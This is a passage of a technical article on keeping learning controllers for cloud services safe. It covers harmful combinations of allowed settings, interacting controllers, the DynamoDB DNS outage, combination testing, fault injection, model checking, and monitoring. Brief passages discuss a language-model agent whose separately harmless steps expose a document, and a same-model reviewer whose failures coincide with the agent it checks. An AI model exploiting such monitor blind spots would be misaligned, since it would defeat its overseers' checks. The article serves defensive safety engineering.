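A person should approve each wider bound, and the gateway should keep the previous one so that the operator can restore it immediately. If 8 to 12 connections have worked at every load for two weeks, the next range might be 8 to 13. The gateway must keep checking the joint limits, because a wider range allows pairs of settings that the service has never run with, and some may be harmful together even if each setting is safe on its own.

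Retraining produces a new controller, even if its name and code stay the same. The chiller-plant controller retrained every day, which leaves no time for a week in shadow mode. With retraining this frequent, every new version must pass automatic tests before it takes over, and the previous version should keep running if the new one fails. The best value of c for the web service probably changes slowly, so its controller could be retrained once a month, which would leave time to repeat the simulator tests and a week of shadow mode.

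## How individually allowed actions combine into harm

A rollout that widens one bound at a time tests settings more thoroughly than it tests combinations of them. A harmful combination is a set of actions that each pass every check and together cause harm. There are four kinds:

- Two settings are each safe at their new values, but not both at once, because they use up the same limited resource.
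- Small steps add up. Each check looks at one step, and no check compares the result with the starting point.
- Two controllers act on one system, and each one's check assumes that the other will change nothing.
- An action is safe only in a certain order or at a certain time, and the system has changed between the check and the action.

### Settings that are safe apart and unsafe together

In the web service's original ranges, n has 37 possible values and c has 21, which makes 777 pairs. Every value of n or c is safe if the other is low enough, but 250 of the pairs need more than the database's 400 connections.

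Suppose nobody had known about the database's limit, and a controller tried pairs at random. Each trial would have a 250/777 chance of exceeding the limit, or about 32%. The probability that at least one of ten independent trials would exceed it is 1 − (527/777)¹⁰, or about 98%. Raising the lower bound on n from 4 to 8 increases that probability to 99%, because the change removes only safe pairs.

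The gateway blocks these 250 pairs because the designer read the database's manual. In a larger system, somebody has to find the dangerous pairs before the gateway can block them. The chiller plants' 12 settings form 66 pairs, and PostgreSQL's 300 parameters form 44,850, not counting groups of three.

Google Cloud (2019) traced an outage on 2 June 2019 to two "normally-benign misconfigurations" and a software bug. One misconfiguration allowed maintenance software to stop the programs that control Google's network. The other made the clusters running those programs eligible for a rare type of maintenance. The bug let one maintenance event stop clusters in several locations at once. When the rare event began at one site, the software stopped network control at several. The network ran without it for a few minutes and then lost much of its capacity, and customers had heavy packet loss for three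 to four and a half hours. Google halted the maintenance software and decided to make its clusters reject such requests regardless of which program sent them.

### Why exploration finds these pairs first

A service can run for years without reaching a harmful pair of settings because its operating rule links them. If c has always been 10, n × c cannot exceed 400 at any load. An engineer may have chosen 10 after an outage that nobody now remembers.

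Exploration breaks this tie. A controller that acts at random in one minute out of ten makes an average of ten random trials in 100 minutes. Making the random changes smaller helps only while the service is far from the limit. If a controller at (16, 10) changes each setting by at most one, it uses no more than 187 connections. At (20, 20), three of the nine pairs it can reach use more than 400 connections.

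The reward can favour pairs of actions that are each allowed but harmful together. On a quiet night with 16 servers, the controller may correctly learn that 25 connections per server give the fastest responses. If it uses the same setting during the day with 30 servers, they will try to open 750 connections. The reward may not fall enough to correct the mistake if the service averages response times only over the requests it answers, because failed requests are then left out. Spare servers and unused connections both count as waste, so two savings that rely on the same reserve can each look like an improvement.

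As a precaution, Zhang and colleagues suggest that OnlineTune could try configurations on copies of the database, replaying recorded work, and change the live settings only when it finds a promising one. This would catch harmful pairs of database settings, but it would catch the web service's problem only if the test also included enough servers, or enough simulated connections, to reach the limit.

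### Small steps that add up

Suppose the web service limited removals to 10% of the current servers each minute, rather than to 2 servers. A faulty controller that always removed the maximum would stay within the limit at every step, but after ten minutes only 40 × 0.9¹⁰ servers, or about 14, would remain. At a load of 3,000 requests a second, more than half the requests would then fail.

Rounding also matters when the limit is a percentage. After ten minutes, 17 servers remain if the gateway rounds each allowance down to a whole server, but only 11 remain if it rounds up, as Kubernetes does. The service's actual limit of 2 removals a minute leaves 20.

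The spare-capacity rule stops these removals if the load reading is right, but it cannot stop steps whose effects add up in something it doesn't measure. Suppose a controller replaces one server a minute in a service of 30, always starting the new one first. The number of ready servers never falls below 30, so every check on n passes. But after half an hour all 30 servers are new, and if they keep frequently used data in memory, each has had to reload it from the database. Replacing one every ten minutes might cause no trouble.

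### Two controllers on one system

Suppose one controller sets the number of servers, n, another sets the connections per server, c, and the service has 20 servers with 16 connections each. The first controller proposes 24 servers and calculates 24 × 16 = 384 connections, which is allowed. At the same moment, the second proposes 20 connections per server and calculates 20 × 20 = 400, which is also allowed. Together, the two changes would require 24 × 20 = 480 connections, which is over the limit.

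Controllers can also react to each other's changes. When responses are slow, one controller might add servers while another adds database connections. If the database is causing the delay, both changes send it more simultaneous queries and slow it down further, so both controllers act again.

Kubernetes offers a horizontal autoscaler, which changes the number of copies of a service, and a vertical one, which changes how much processor time and memory each copy requests. Gardener's *Shoot Pod Autoscaling Best Practices* warns that using both on the same measurements requires care. Problems arise because utilisation is defined as a copy's processor use divided by the processor time it requests.

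For example, suppose a service needs 6 processor cores in total and runs 10 copies. The vertical autoscaler sets each copy's request to twice its use, which keeps utilisation at 50%. The horizontal autoscaler has a target of 60%, so it reduces the number of copies to ⌈10 × 50 ÷ 60⌉ = 9. Each remaining copy does more work, so the vertical autoscaler raises the requests and utilisation returns to 50%. The horizontal autoscaler then cuts the number to 8, and later to 7, 6 and 5, where rounding up stops the decline. The load hasn't changed, but the service now runs on half as many copies and will lose a fifth of its capacity if one fails.

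*Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2024) collects 16 Kubernetes failures caused by interactions between controllers, between parts of one controller, or between controllers and outside events. In one case, the scheduler, which places copies on machines, treated an even spread as a preference and also favoured a certain type of machine. The descheduler, which evicts badly placed copies, treated the even spread as a requirement. It kept evicting copies, a third controller kept replacing them, and the scheduler kept putting the replacements in the wrong places, in an endless cycle.

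Mobile phone networks have the same problem on a larger scale, because an operator may run control programs from several suppliers. *ZODIAC* (Fang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes three types of conflict between such programs. In a direct conflict, two programs set the same parameter to different values. In an indirect conflict, they change different parameters that push the same measurement in opposite directions. In an implicit conflict, each program can stay within its own limits while together they break a limit of the whole network. Implicit conflicts are the hardest to foresee because suppliers rarely test their programs together.

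*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) describes one program that saves energy and another that moves users between cells to balance the load. Together they can leave many of the moved users with a poor signal and more dropped handovers. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a sudden rise in traffic that prompts one controller to change routes, another to add computing resources and a third to adjust radio capacity. Each changes the conditions that the others measure, so they may keep reacting to one another's changes. Both examples are illustrations, and measurements are scarcer. Wadud, Sinha and colleagues (2026) reviewed 106 papers in *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* and found a lack of end-to-end tests of implicit conflicts.

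### Why safe sets do not simply combine

Computing a separate shield for each requirement and allowing only the actions that pass all of them can leave the controller with no allowed action.

Suppose maintenance has again cut the database's limit to 150 connections. The load is 2,400 requests a second, and 30 servers are ready, with 5 connections each and none on order. The servers can carry the load, and the total is exactly 150. The state is also in the safe set for each requirement:

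- To keep carrying the load, the controller can order servers as the load rises. The shield calculation requires 24 + 6 = 30 ready servers, and there are 30.
- To stay within 150 connections, the controller can keep 30 servers for as long as it likes.

No course of action keeps both the load and the database connections within their limits. The load may pass 3,000 in just over three minutes. A shield for the load would require at least two more servers now, but a shield for the connections would stop those servers from connecting to the database when they start.

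He and Yu (2026), in *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, give the general counterexample. From some state, one action satisfies requirement A forever but breaks requirement B, another satisfies B forever but breaks A, and no action satisfies both. The state is in the safe set for A and in the safe set for B, but the safe set for both requirements together is empty. In general,

safe set for (A and B) ⊆ (safe set for A) ∩ (safe set for B),

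and the left side can be much smaller. For the web service under maintenance, it is empty too. The load can always climb to 4,000, which takes 40 servers and at least 200 connections.

Two simple placement rules can conflict in the same way. In another case that Liu and colleagues collected, a cluster had two machines in one zone and one in another. One rule said that the numbers of copies on any two machines could differ by at most 1, and the other said the same about zones. Five copies fitted, with 2 and 1 on the machines in the first zone and 2 on the machine in the second, but a sixth could not be placed. With six copies, the machine rule requires 2 on each machine, which puts 4 in one zone and 2 in the other. The zone rule requires 3 in each zone, which puts 3 on the single machine and leaves another machine with 1. The rules would not have conflicted if the zones had the same number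 of machines.

A designer should therefore compute a single safe set for all the requirements that share a resource. With separate calculations, He and Yu's system guarantees only that no limit is broken at the current step. That guarantee still holds when the requirements are combined, but anything stronger needs one jointly computed safe set. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) finds the same conflict in continuous control, at a state where no permitted input satisfies both of two safety conditions. It adds a third condition that keeps the system away from such states. For the web service, the third condition could be that maintenance may start only if the load will stay below 3,000 until the maintenance ends.

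### Actions that are safe in one order or at one time only

Order mattered in the earlier web service example because 20 servers opened their extra connections before two of them had left. Language-model agents can make the same kind of mistake with documents. In an example from *No Attack Required* (2026), an agent gives an outside collaborator permission to edit a document and then publishes it. Each step is harmless alone, but together they let the collaborator change what the public sees.

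A controller can also cause harm by responding to a reading at the wrong time. In one of the Kubernetes failures, the autoscaler added copies in response to high processor use. This would have been right an hour later, but at that point the high use came from new copies starting up. The added copies also had to start up, which kept processor use high, so the autoscaler continued adding copies until it reached the maximum.

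### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

The best-documented recent case of individually allowed actions combining into harm involved no machine learning. On the night of 19 October 2025, customers in one of Amazon's main regions lost access to DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses.

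One program, the planner, regularly writes a plan that lists which load balancers should receive traffic and in what proportions. Three copies of a second program, the enactor, run independently in different data centres and apply the plans, so that updates continue if one copy fails. Before an enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. After finishing, it deletes plans that are much older than the one it just applied.

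The failure took five steps:

1. One enactor checked its plan and began applying it, but unusual delays held it up.
2. The planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. A second enactor quickly applied one of the newer plans everywhere and started its clean-up.
4. The first enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it ran, but was now out of date.
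5. The second enactor's clean-up found this old plan and deleted it, although it was now in use. The main address then had no network addresses behind it.

Applying a plan and deleting an old one were both routine actions. The check and the clean-up rule each worked as written, but their timing caused the harm.

Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained in a talk that an enactor had to hold a lock to update an address, and that an enactor that failed to get the lock waited and tried again (automatic transcript in Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*). This time, one enactor failed several times in a row and fell far behind. The lock ensured that only one enactor changed an address at a time, but nothing required the late enactor to check again whether its plan was still current once it got the lock.

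The automation could not repair the damage either. According to Howard, every update saved a pointer to the plan it replaced so that operators could go back to it. With the active plan deleted, there was nothing to point to, and every later update failed. Engineers had to restore the entries by hand. The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and they had restored the DNS information by 2:25 a.m.

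The effects on other services lasted until the following afternoon, partly because of a second harmful combination. A backlog delayed the network configuration of newly started servers. The health checker for Amazon's load balancers put these servers into service before their configuration had arrived, so their checks alternately failed and passed. The health checker kept removing healthy capacity and putting it back, and the extra work slowed it until automatic failover removed still more capacity. Engineers switched off the failover at 9:36. AWS later planned a limit on how much capacity one load balancer may remove through failover.

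AWS also switched off the planner and enactors worldwide, because the same sequence could have occurred in any region. Howard said engineers deployed the corrected software to the first region on 24 October and to the rest by 28 October. He also said the original design had been correct, but the code had diverged from it over the years. A review of the design alone would therefore have missed the fault.

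*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) reproduces the fault in a small formal model. In the model, the active plan is never deleted if an enactor receives a plan, applies it and cleans up in one uninterrupted step, but it can be deleted if these are three separate steps, because another enactor can then act between them.

### Limits on the shared quantity

If the designer knows which quantity causes the harm, the gateway should limit that quantity directly. For the web service, this is the total number of connections, and limiting it guards against both a harmful pair of settings and a clash between two controllers. Separate bounds on n and c would also work, but would leave connections unused, as calculated earlier.

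The gateway has to count changes that are still under way. Suppose 20 servers hold 16 connections each, and 4 more servers are starting. The database has 320 open connections, 80 below its limit, but the new servers will open another 64, which leaves only 16. Raising c by 1 on all 24 servers would take 24 connections, so the gateway should refuse it.

Small steps need a budget that limits their total over a longer period. The web service could allow 2 removals a minute but no more than 10 in any half hour. After ten minutes, a faulty controller could then have cut 40 servers to 30 instead of to 20, and an engineer would have another 20 minutes to notice before the next removal. Going from 40 servers to 16 after a peak would take an hour instead of 12 minutes and use about 7.5 extra server-hours. Like the rate limit, this budget has to cover every removal.

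### SmartOClock's shared budgets

A central gateway may be too slow or too fragile when thousands of machines make decisions every few milliseconds. *SmartOClock* (Stojkovic, Misra and colleagues, 2024) solved this problem for overclocking, running a processor above its rated speed. Overclocking helps a service handle a short peak in demand, but it draws more power and wears the processor out sooner.

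The servers in a rack share one power limit. If their total draw exceeds it, a safety mechanism called power capping slows the processors down. One server can usually overclock without reaching the limit, but many overclocking at once may exceed it. Overclocking also wears out processors, and the wear accumulates. For one workload, a model predicted that over five days the processor would age less than two days without overclocking and more than ten days with constant overclocking. Overclocking for a quarter of the time kept the ageing within five days.

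SmartOClock gives each server its own share of the rack's power. Suppose a rack has a limit of 1,300 watts and two servers, X and Y, which normally draw 400 and 300 watts at nine in the morning. That leaves 600 watts. Past records show that X usually wants 50 extra watts for overclocking and Y wants 100, so SmartOClock divides the 600 watts in the ratio 1 to 2:

X: 400 + 200 = 600 watts

Y: 300 + 400 = 700 watts.

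The shares add up to 1,300, so the rack stays within its limit if each server stays within its share, and no server needs approval before overclocking. SmartOClock sets a separate bound for each server, but it recalculates these bounds every week and varies them by time of day, so they waste less than fixed ones. Each processor also has a weekly allowance of overclocking time, which limits wear.

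Because predictions can be wrong, a server may explore by drawing more power than its share. It adds a small step, such as 20 watts, and waits about 30 seconds. If the rack reaches 95% of its limit, it warns every server, and exploring servers undo one step and wait longer before trying again. If power capping begins, they return to their original shares.

Stojkovic and colleagues simulated this with six weeks of records from Microsoft's data centres. The table gives the results for the racks that used the most power.

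| Method | Capping events, relative to perfect knowledge | Successful overclocking requests | Processor speed compared with no overclocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central controller with perfect knowledge | 1.0 | 92% | 18.6% higher |
| Every request granted | 118.6 | 55% | 3.7% lower |
| Shares, no exploration | 5.5 | 72% | 12.2% higher |
| Shares, exploration without warnings | 27.4 | 81% | 8.1% higher |
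| SmartOClock | 6.3 | 89% | 16.4% higher |

When every server could overclock at any time, the processors ran slower than if none had overclocked. The last three rows are the most relevant to learning controllers. Exploration without warnings caused five times as many capping events as no exploration. With a warning based on the rack's total power draw, exploration caused only slightly more capping events than no exploration, and far more requests succeeded. A server that explores needs some measurement of the rack's total power draw, because its own draw doesn't show how close the rack is to its limit.

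SmartOClock still had about six times as many capping events as a controller with perfect knowledge. One reason may be that servers explore at the same time. If all 28 servers in a rack took a 20-watt step within the same half minute, they would add 560 watts before any could respond to a warning.

The researchers also tested SmartOClock on 36 real servers. With a reduced power limit and a high load, its slowest responses were 8.4% faster than when the system granted every request, and other jobs on the same rack completed 10.4% more work. Microsoft's production trial on 56 servers did not yet include coordination across the cluster, so the evidence for shared budgets comes from the 36-server test cluster and the simulation.

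### One controller at a time

The simplest way to prevent two controllers from conflicting is to give one of them both settings. Google Cloud's *Vertical Pod autoscaling* recommends a single multidimensional autoscaler for changing both the number and the size of copies. Alternatively, the horizontal autoscaler can follow a custom or external measurement, such as the number of incoming requests per copy. A change in the CPU or memory reserved for each copy then no longer affects it directly. The two autoscalers still share the same machines, so the total they may reserve needs a limit.

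If both controllers have to remain, they can take turns. In the web service, one could set n on even minutes and the other c on odd minutes, each starting from the values that the gateway last applied. With 24 servers already approved, the second controller would calculate that 24 × 20 = 480 connections is too many and propose 16 per server instead. Each controller would act half as often, which matters for n when the load is rising. The owner would have to recalculate the spare capacity for a two-minute interval between actions, and keep 10 extra servers instead of 8.

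### Locks with fresh checks

Turns only work if each controller finishes on time. The gateway can enforce them with a lock, together with a version number that goes up by one at every change:

1. Take a lock that covers both n and c.
2. Read the current settings, the changes still under way, the load and the version number.
3. Check the proposed action against these values, not the ones the controller used.
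4. Apply the change only if the version number is still the same, and increase the number in the same operation.
5. Release the lock when the change is complete.

The lock should expire after a few minutes, or a crashed program could hold it forever. But expiry creates the danger that Amazon's late enactor posed, because a program may stall, lose its lock without detecting the loss, and then resume and carry out its old action. Step 4 prevents this, because another change will have raised the version number in the meantime. He and Yu use these version checks and also recheck that the permission for an action is still valid. In one test they put the whole check and a reservation of capacity into a single database transaction, so nothing could change between the two.

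The gateway has to test the condition that made an action safe, because a version number does not reflect changes outside the gateway. If a removal was safe at a load of 1,000 and the gateway carries it out ten minutes later at 2,500, it is no longer safe, even though the settings may not have changed. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) lists such a condition for each of 16 operations. For instance, an agent may restart a job only if it is still marked as failed, and resume one only if it is still paused. Every operation also requires that nobody has already carried it out. This kind of check allows an action based on an old reading if the condition still holds.

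Holding a lock for the whole change takes time, but the web service can wait because it acts only once a minute. According to the formal model's author, Amazon split the enactors' work into separate steps so that one slow update would not delay the others. A system that cannot hold its lock throughout should at least repeat the check as part of the final write. Its clean-up should also check whether a plan is in use before deleting it, however old the plan is.

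## Testing for harmful combinations and weighing a clean result

A lock or a limit on total connections protects the web service only from combinations that its designer already knows about. The designer has to search for others on a copy of the system before the live controller reaches them by exploring. It makes sense to start with the search methods that take the least effort, because the more demanding ones are then needed only for faults that the first methods miss.

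### Testing the extreme corners

The quickest search sets every setting to its lowest or highest value and tries each combination. The web service has four of these combinations, or corners: (8, 5), (8, 25), (40, 5) and (40, 25). The last one needs 1,000 connections, so testing it would reveal the database's limit even to an engineer who had never read the manual. With ten settings, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners to test.

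If harm only increases as each setting moves in one direction, the worst case is the combination with every setting at its most harmful limit, and if that combination passes, all the others will too. Total connections behave this way, but many other quantities do not. For example, testing only the limits of MySQL's thread cap would cover 0, which means no cap, but miss 1, which nearly stops the database.

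Once the gateway enforces the connection limit, (40, 25) can no longer occur. The designer should then test the corners of the region that remains, including (16, 25) and (40, 10), which both use exactly 400 connections.

### Covering every pair of values

Suppose a controller has ten settings and the designer chooses five values of each to test. Testing all 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations would take about 186 years at ten minutes a test. If harm needs only two settings to have particular values, the designer only has to test every pair of values. The ten settings form 45 pairs, each with 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, for a total of 1,125 pairs of values.

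One test gives a value to all ten settings, so it covers 45 of the 1,125 pairs at once. No set of fewer than 25 tests can cover them all, and 45 tests are enough:

1. Number the levels 0 to 4, and choose two numbers a and b from the same range. Give the first five settings the levels a, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b, subtracting 5 from any result until it is below 5. The 25 choices of a and b make 25 tests, in which any two of these settings go through all 25 pairs of levels.
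2. In the same tests, give settings six to ten the same levels as settings one to five. The only pairs still missing are those in which a setting and its twin have different levels.
3. Add 20 tests in which the first five settings all have one level and the last five all have another.

These 45 tests take seven and a half hours and can still miss harm that occurs only when three settings have particular values. There are 15,000 combinations of three values, and each test covers 120, so the 45 tests cover at most 5,400, or 36%. Covering all of them would take at least 125 tests.

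For example, suppose the tests treat the database's connection limit as a third setting, which is normally 400 and falls to 150 during maintenance. A limit of 400 allows 20 servers with 10 connections each. A limit of 150 allows 20 servers with 5 connections each, or 8 servers with 10 each. Three tests can therefore cover all three pairs and pass, although 20 servers with 10 connections each would exceed the limit during maintenance.

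If the gateway changes a value during a test, the pairs that included the original value remain untested, so the designer should build the tests only from combinations that the gateway allows. Pair coverage also doesn't account for the order of changes, because each test keeps its settings fixed.

*Automated Server Testing* (2022) describes a platform at ByteDance that generates test traffic using combination testing and fuzzing, which feeds software random or altered inputs. In 2021 the platform stopped 434 valid issues from reaching production. That total covers all the platform's methods, so it does not measure the value of combination testing alone.

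### Searching a simulator for the worst case

Adversarial search can find harmful sequences of loads, delays and false readings. A program generates sequences and runs each one through a simulated service with the real controller and gateway code. It scores how close the service came to harm, slightly alters the worst sequences, and runs the new versions.

The score should be a margin, because a pass or fail result gives the program no direction to search in. For connections, it could be 400 minus the highest number the servers tried to hold at once. The move from (20, 20) to (18, 22) ends with a margin of 4, but if the servers open their new connections too early, the margin falls to −40 during the move, which a score based only on the final settings would not show.

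If the load can rise, stay level or fall each minute, there are 59,049 ten-minute patterns, and a program can try them all. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ one-hour patterns, which is too many to try, so the program has to rely on the score to guide its search and may get stuck on a mediocre series. An owner can check the search by planting a known fault, such as a missing version check, and measuring how long the program takes to find it.

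A harsher test replaces the controller with one trained to cause as much harm as it can through the gateway. If that controller finds no harmful combination, an ordinary learner is less likely to find one by accident. But neither kind of search can find harm that the simulator leaves out, so if the simulator omits the shared log disk, neither will show the backups running out of space.

### Injecting faults into a real controller

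Fault injection runs the actual controller on a test system and disturbs it. *Automatic Reliability Testing for Cluster Management Controllers* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2022) presents Sieve, which does this for Kubernetes controllers. Sieve first records a run without faults. It then repeats the run many times with a disturbance at a chosen point, and compares what the controller created and deleted each time with the fault-free run.

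They tested ten controllers that manage databases and similar software, and found 46 new faults.

| Disturbance | Example | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| A crash between two changes | A controller records a larger disk size, crashes before requesting the disk, and never requests it after restarting | 11 |
| An out-of-date reading | A controller sees an old deletion mark and deletes a new database that has the same name | 19 |
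| A missed change | A controller misses a brief deletion mark and never removes the storage | 7 |
| Found indirectly during the tests | A controller wrongly assumes that Kubernetes lists copies in a fixed order | 9 |

The timing of a disturbance can determine whether a test exposes a fault. One fault appeared only if the controller crashed within a window of about 0.7 milliseconds during a 440-second test. Crashing it once per run at a random moment would hit that window about once in 630,000 runs. Sieve uses the recorded run to find such moments and skips disturbances that could not affect what the controller does. For one controller, this reduced more than 140,000 possible tests to 584. Testing took less than seven hours per controller on 11 machines, and only 8 of 227 alarms were false.

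Error messages and crashes revealed 5 of the 46 faults. In one case, a controller deleted a working proxy, cutting off a database's users, and later recreated it. The final state was correct, and only the count of deletions exposed the fault.

Most of these faults arose within a single controller rather than from conflicts between controllers. The 30 in the first two rows came from a controller mishandling a crash or an old reading. The missed deletion mark was an interaction, because a second controller set the mark and removed the copy before the first had seen the mark.

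The owner of the web service could crash the gateway after it lowers c but before it raises n, or give it a load reading from ten minutes earlier. For language-model agents, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) proposes crashing the agent at five points in a task. One is after an action has taken effect but before the agent has recorded it, when a restarted agent might repeat the action.

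Sun and colleagues call Sieve "neither sound nor complete", meaning it can raise false alarms and miss real faults. It tries only the kinds of disturbance built into it, during workloads the user supplies.

### Model checking the controllers together

A model checker explores every order in which the parts of a simplified system can act. It takes the most effort because somebody has to write the model. Liu and colleagues built Kivi, a model checker for Kubernetes. They wrote models of six controllers, mostly from the source code, and added events such as machine failures. The user states a property, such as that a service must never have fewer than three copies, and Kivi checks it on the smallest cluster first, then on larger ones, up to six machines with six copies per machine.

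They tested Kivi on eight of the 16 failures they had collected. Four involved several controllers, one involved conflicting rules inside the scheduler, and three involved a controller and an outside event. Kivi found all eight and raised no false alarms on corrected versions. Each failure could be reproduced with at most three machines and six copies. Most checks took under 100 seconds, and the longest took less than 25 minutes. Without the small-first approach, checks ran out of time at 50 machines or fewer.

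Kivi also found two new faults in how the descheduler chooses copies to evict. The descheduler considered each placement rule separately, even when no placement could satisfy them all, and it counted full machines as available. These faults caused endless cycles only because other controllers kept replacing the evicted copies.

Small models can miss harm that depends on an absolute number. Six servers with 25 connections each use only 150, so a six-server model of the web service would never reach the limit of 400. The owner would have to lower the limit in proportion, to 60.

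Kivi also treats each pass through a controller's loop as one uninterrupted step, so it would miss a fault like the one behind the DynamoDB outage. A model of the web service should treat the check, the write and the completion of a change as separate steps.

Even a mathematical proof about a controller depends on the specifications it uses. *Who Watches the Watchers?* (Gu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a formally verified controller for ZooKeeper that still had a bug because the specification of ZooKeeper's interface left out misconfigurations. Sun (2025), who worked on both Sieve and the verification project, writes that testing can catch bugs that arise between verified and unverified systems.

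### How many real failures come from interaction

Gu and colleagues analysed 412 failures of 13 Kubernetes operators, which are controllers that each manage an application such as a database. An operator's interaction with something else caused 215 of the failures.

| What the operator interacted with | Failures |
|---|---|
| The application it managed | 91 |
| Kubernetes itself | 65 |
| The interface through which users give instructions | 50 |
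| Other controllers | 9 |

Conflicts with other controllers therefore caused only about 2% of the failures. Gu and colleagues explain that usually only one operator manages an application. The share could be higher in a system like the web service if two controllers change related settings. The sample also came from resolved issues in each operator's own records, which may leave out failures that nobody could attribute to one operator.

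The study gives more support to testing combinations of settings. In 14 failures, an operator produced a faulty configuration. Eleven of these involved settings that had to agree across machines or components, and the other three involved several settings in one file. None came from a single bad value, so bounds on individual values would not have caught them.

The same researchers built OAT, a tool that gives operators valid commands while injecting faults into the applications they manage. It found 86 new bugs in six operators, but detecting 37 of them required monitors or workloads written for the particular application. For the web service, this means a test should check how many connections the database refused, rather than rely only on the gateway's message that the change succeeded.

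Faults can remain unfixed after they are found. *Garen* (2026) examined 51 bugs in which Kubernetes controllers acted on inconsistent information, and found that many remained unresolved. Maintainers often rejected fixes that would slow the system or break existing software. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) resolved 17 of the unresolved bugs by making related changes take effect together or not at all, which increased response times by less than 3%.

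### What a clean month proves

Suppose the web service's controller passes its tests and staged rollout, then makes 43,200 decisions in 30 days without causing harm. If every decision had the same independent probability p of causing harm, the probability of N clean decisions would be (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

The approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 43,200 decisions, the limit is about 7 in 100,000 per decision. Over a year of 525,600 decisions, a rate at that limit would produce about 36 harmful events. The owner would need three years without a harmful event to bring the limit down to one event a year.

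According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, 29 clean trials put the rate below 10%, 299 below 1% and 2,995 below 0.1%, each with 95% confidence. Bracciale and colleagues use the same rule to plan their experiments and calculate that they need a few hundred runs per interface to claim a damage rate below 1%.

The calculation treats each minute as an independent trial, but consecutive minutes have nearly the same load, software and faults. If harm depends on conditions that last all day, the month contains only 30 independent trials. The upper limit on the chance of a bad day is then 9.5%, or about 35 bad days a year. Because one bad day could contain hundreds of harmful decisions, this limit could allow much more harm than the earlier figure of 36 events.

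The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the test month. If a yearly sale always causes an outage, a month chosen at random has an 11 in 12 chance of missing it. If the controller retrains every night, a clean 30-day month provides only one day of evidence about each of 30 different controllers. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical limits on the risks of AI agents, warns that such limits rest on assumptions that audits do not test.

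Safeguards that tend to fail together can be just as misleading. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports tests of pairs of language-model agents on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to the other. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed in 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap.

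Suppose a language model controls the web service, a copy of it reviews each action, and each fails 1% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail once in 10,000 actions. If both failed in 90% of the actions where at least one did, they would fail together about 95 times as often, in nearly 1% of all actions. A gateway written in ordinary code does not share the model's faults, though it may still rely on the same false load reading.

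A clean test is also weak evidence for a safeguard if the result would have been clean without it. *R-BED* recommends running the same tests with the safeguard on and off. Suppose the owner replays 300 sudden surges on a copy of the service, and requests fail in 60 of them without the spare-capacity rule and in none with it. The failure rate is then probably above 16% without the rule and below 1% with it. We can be at least 90% confident that both limits are right, and if they are, at most about 6% of the failures remain with the rule on (1% divided by 16%).

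### An acceptance list

A reviewer who has to approve the controller can ask for five things:

| Evidence | What the owner should provide | Reasons to withhold approval |
|---|---|---|
| Each constraint works | For every constraint, a test that tried to break it, including during changes and after a crash, with results from the affected system's own measurements | The only evidence is that no violation has occurred in normal use |
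| How often interventions occurred | The number for each constraint, and the total number of decisions | A constraint has never intervened and has no separate test, or the controller relies on one constantly |
| Performance given up | The extra cost and slower responses compared with looser limits on a test copy, such as 5,760 server-hours a month for 8 spare servers | Nobody has measured the cost, or it is so high that operators will probably relax the limit |
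| Combinations searched | The settings and levels tested, whether the tests covered pairs or triples, the faults injected, the sizes of any models, and what the search left out | The tests varied one setting at a time, or the gateway changed test values without anyone correcting the coverage |
| Assumptions that would void the result | A list with numbers, such as load rising by at most 200 requests a second each minute, servers starting within 3 minutes, and no other program changing n or c | An assumption has no measurement behind it, or nobody is responsible for repeating the tests when it stops being true |

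## Monitoring the running controller and falling back

The assumptions behind a controller's tests can stop being true after the controller goes live. A new release may make the servers slower, or a faulty meter may start reporting zeros. The owner therefore needs a monitor and a fallback. The monitor is software that keeps checking the running controller. The fallback is a simple, trusted rule that takes over when the monitor or a person switches the controller off.

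### What to watch and how to respond

A monitor can check the readings that the controller receives, the actions it proposes, their effects on the system, and how long the controller takes to decide. When a check fails, the monitor can ignore the data, hold the last action, switch to the fallback or undo a change. For the web service, the alarms might look like this:

| What the monitor checks | Alarm | Response |
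|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The load reading is zero, but the load balancer counted 2,000 requests in the last second | Ignore the reading and use the load balancer's count |
| The controller's delays | No proposal has arrived for this minute's decision | Hold the connections per server (c), but keep adding servers |
| Outputs | The gateway changed more than half of the controller's proposals in the last hour | Switch to the fallback |
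| Effects on the system | The share of slow responses doubled within five minutes of a rise in c, at a steady load | Undo the rise |

Holding the last action can be unsafe because the load keeps changing. Suppose a removal has just left the service with exactly 8 spare servers, enough for four minutes of growth. If the controller misses its next decision and the gateway holds the number of servers, requests may fail before any new server is ready. The gateway should assume that the load is rising at its fastest and order 2 servers for every minute without a decision, lowering c if the total would pass 400 connections. To hold safely for two minutes, the service would have to keep 12 spare servers.

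Undoing a change makes sense only if the change probably caused the harm. If the load doubled just after c went up, going back to the old c might make responses even slower.

### Google's cooling system of 2018

In 2018 Google let software control the cooling in several of its data centres directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that an earlier version only made recommendations, which operators found too laborious to carry out by hand. Every five minutes the new system took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks in the cloud predicted how different actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system chose the action with the lowest predicted energy use that met the safety constraints. It had eight safety mechanisms:

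1. The software estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence.
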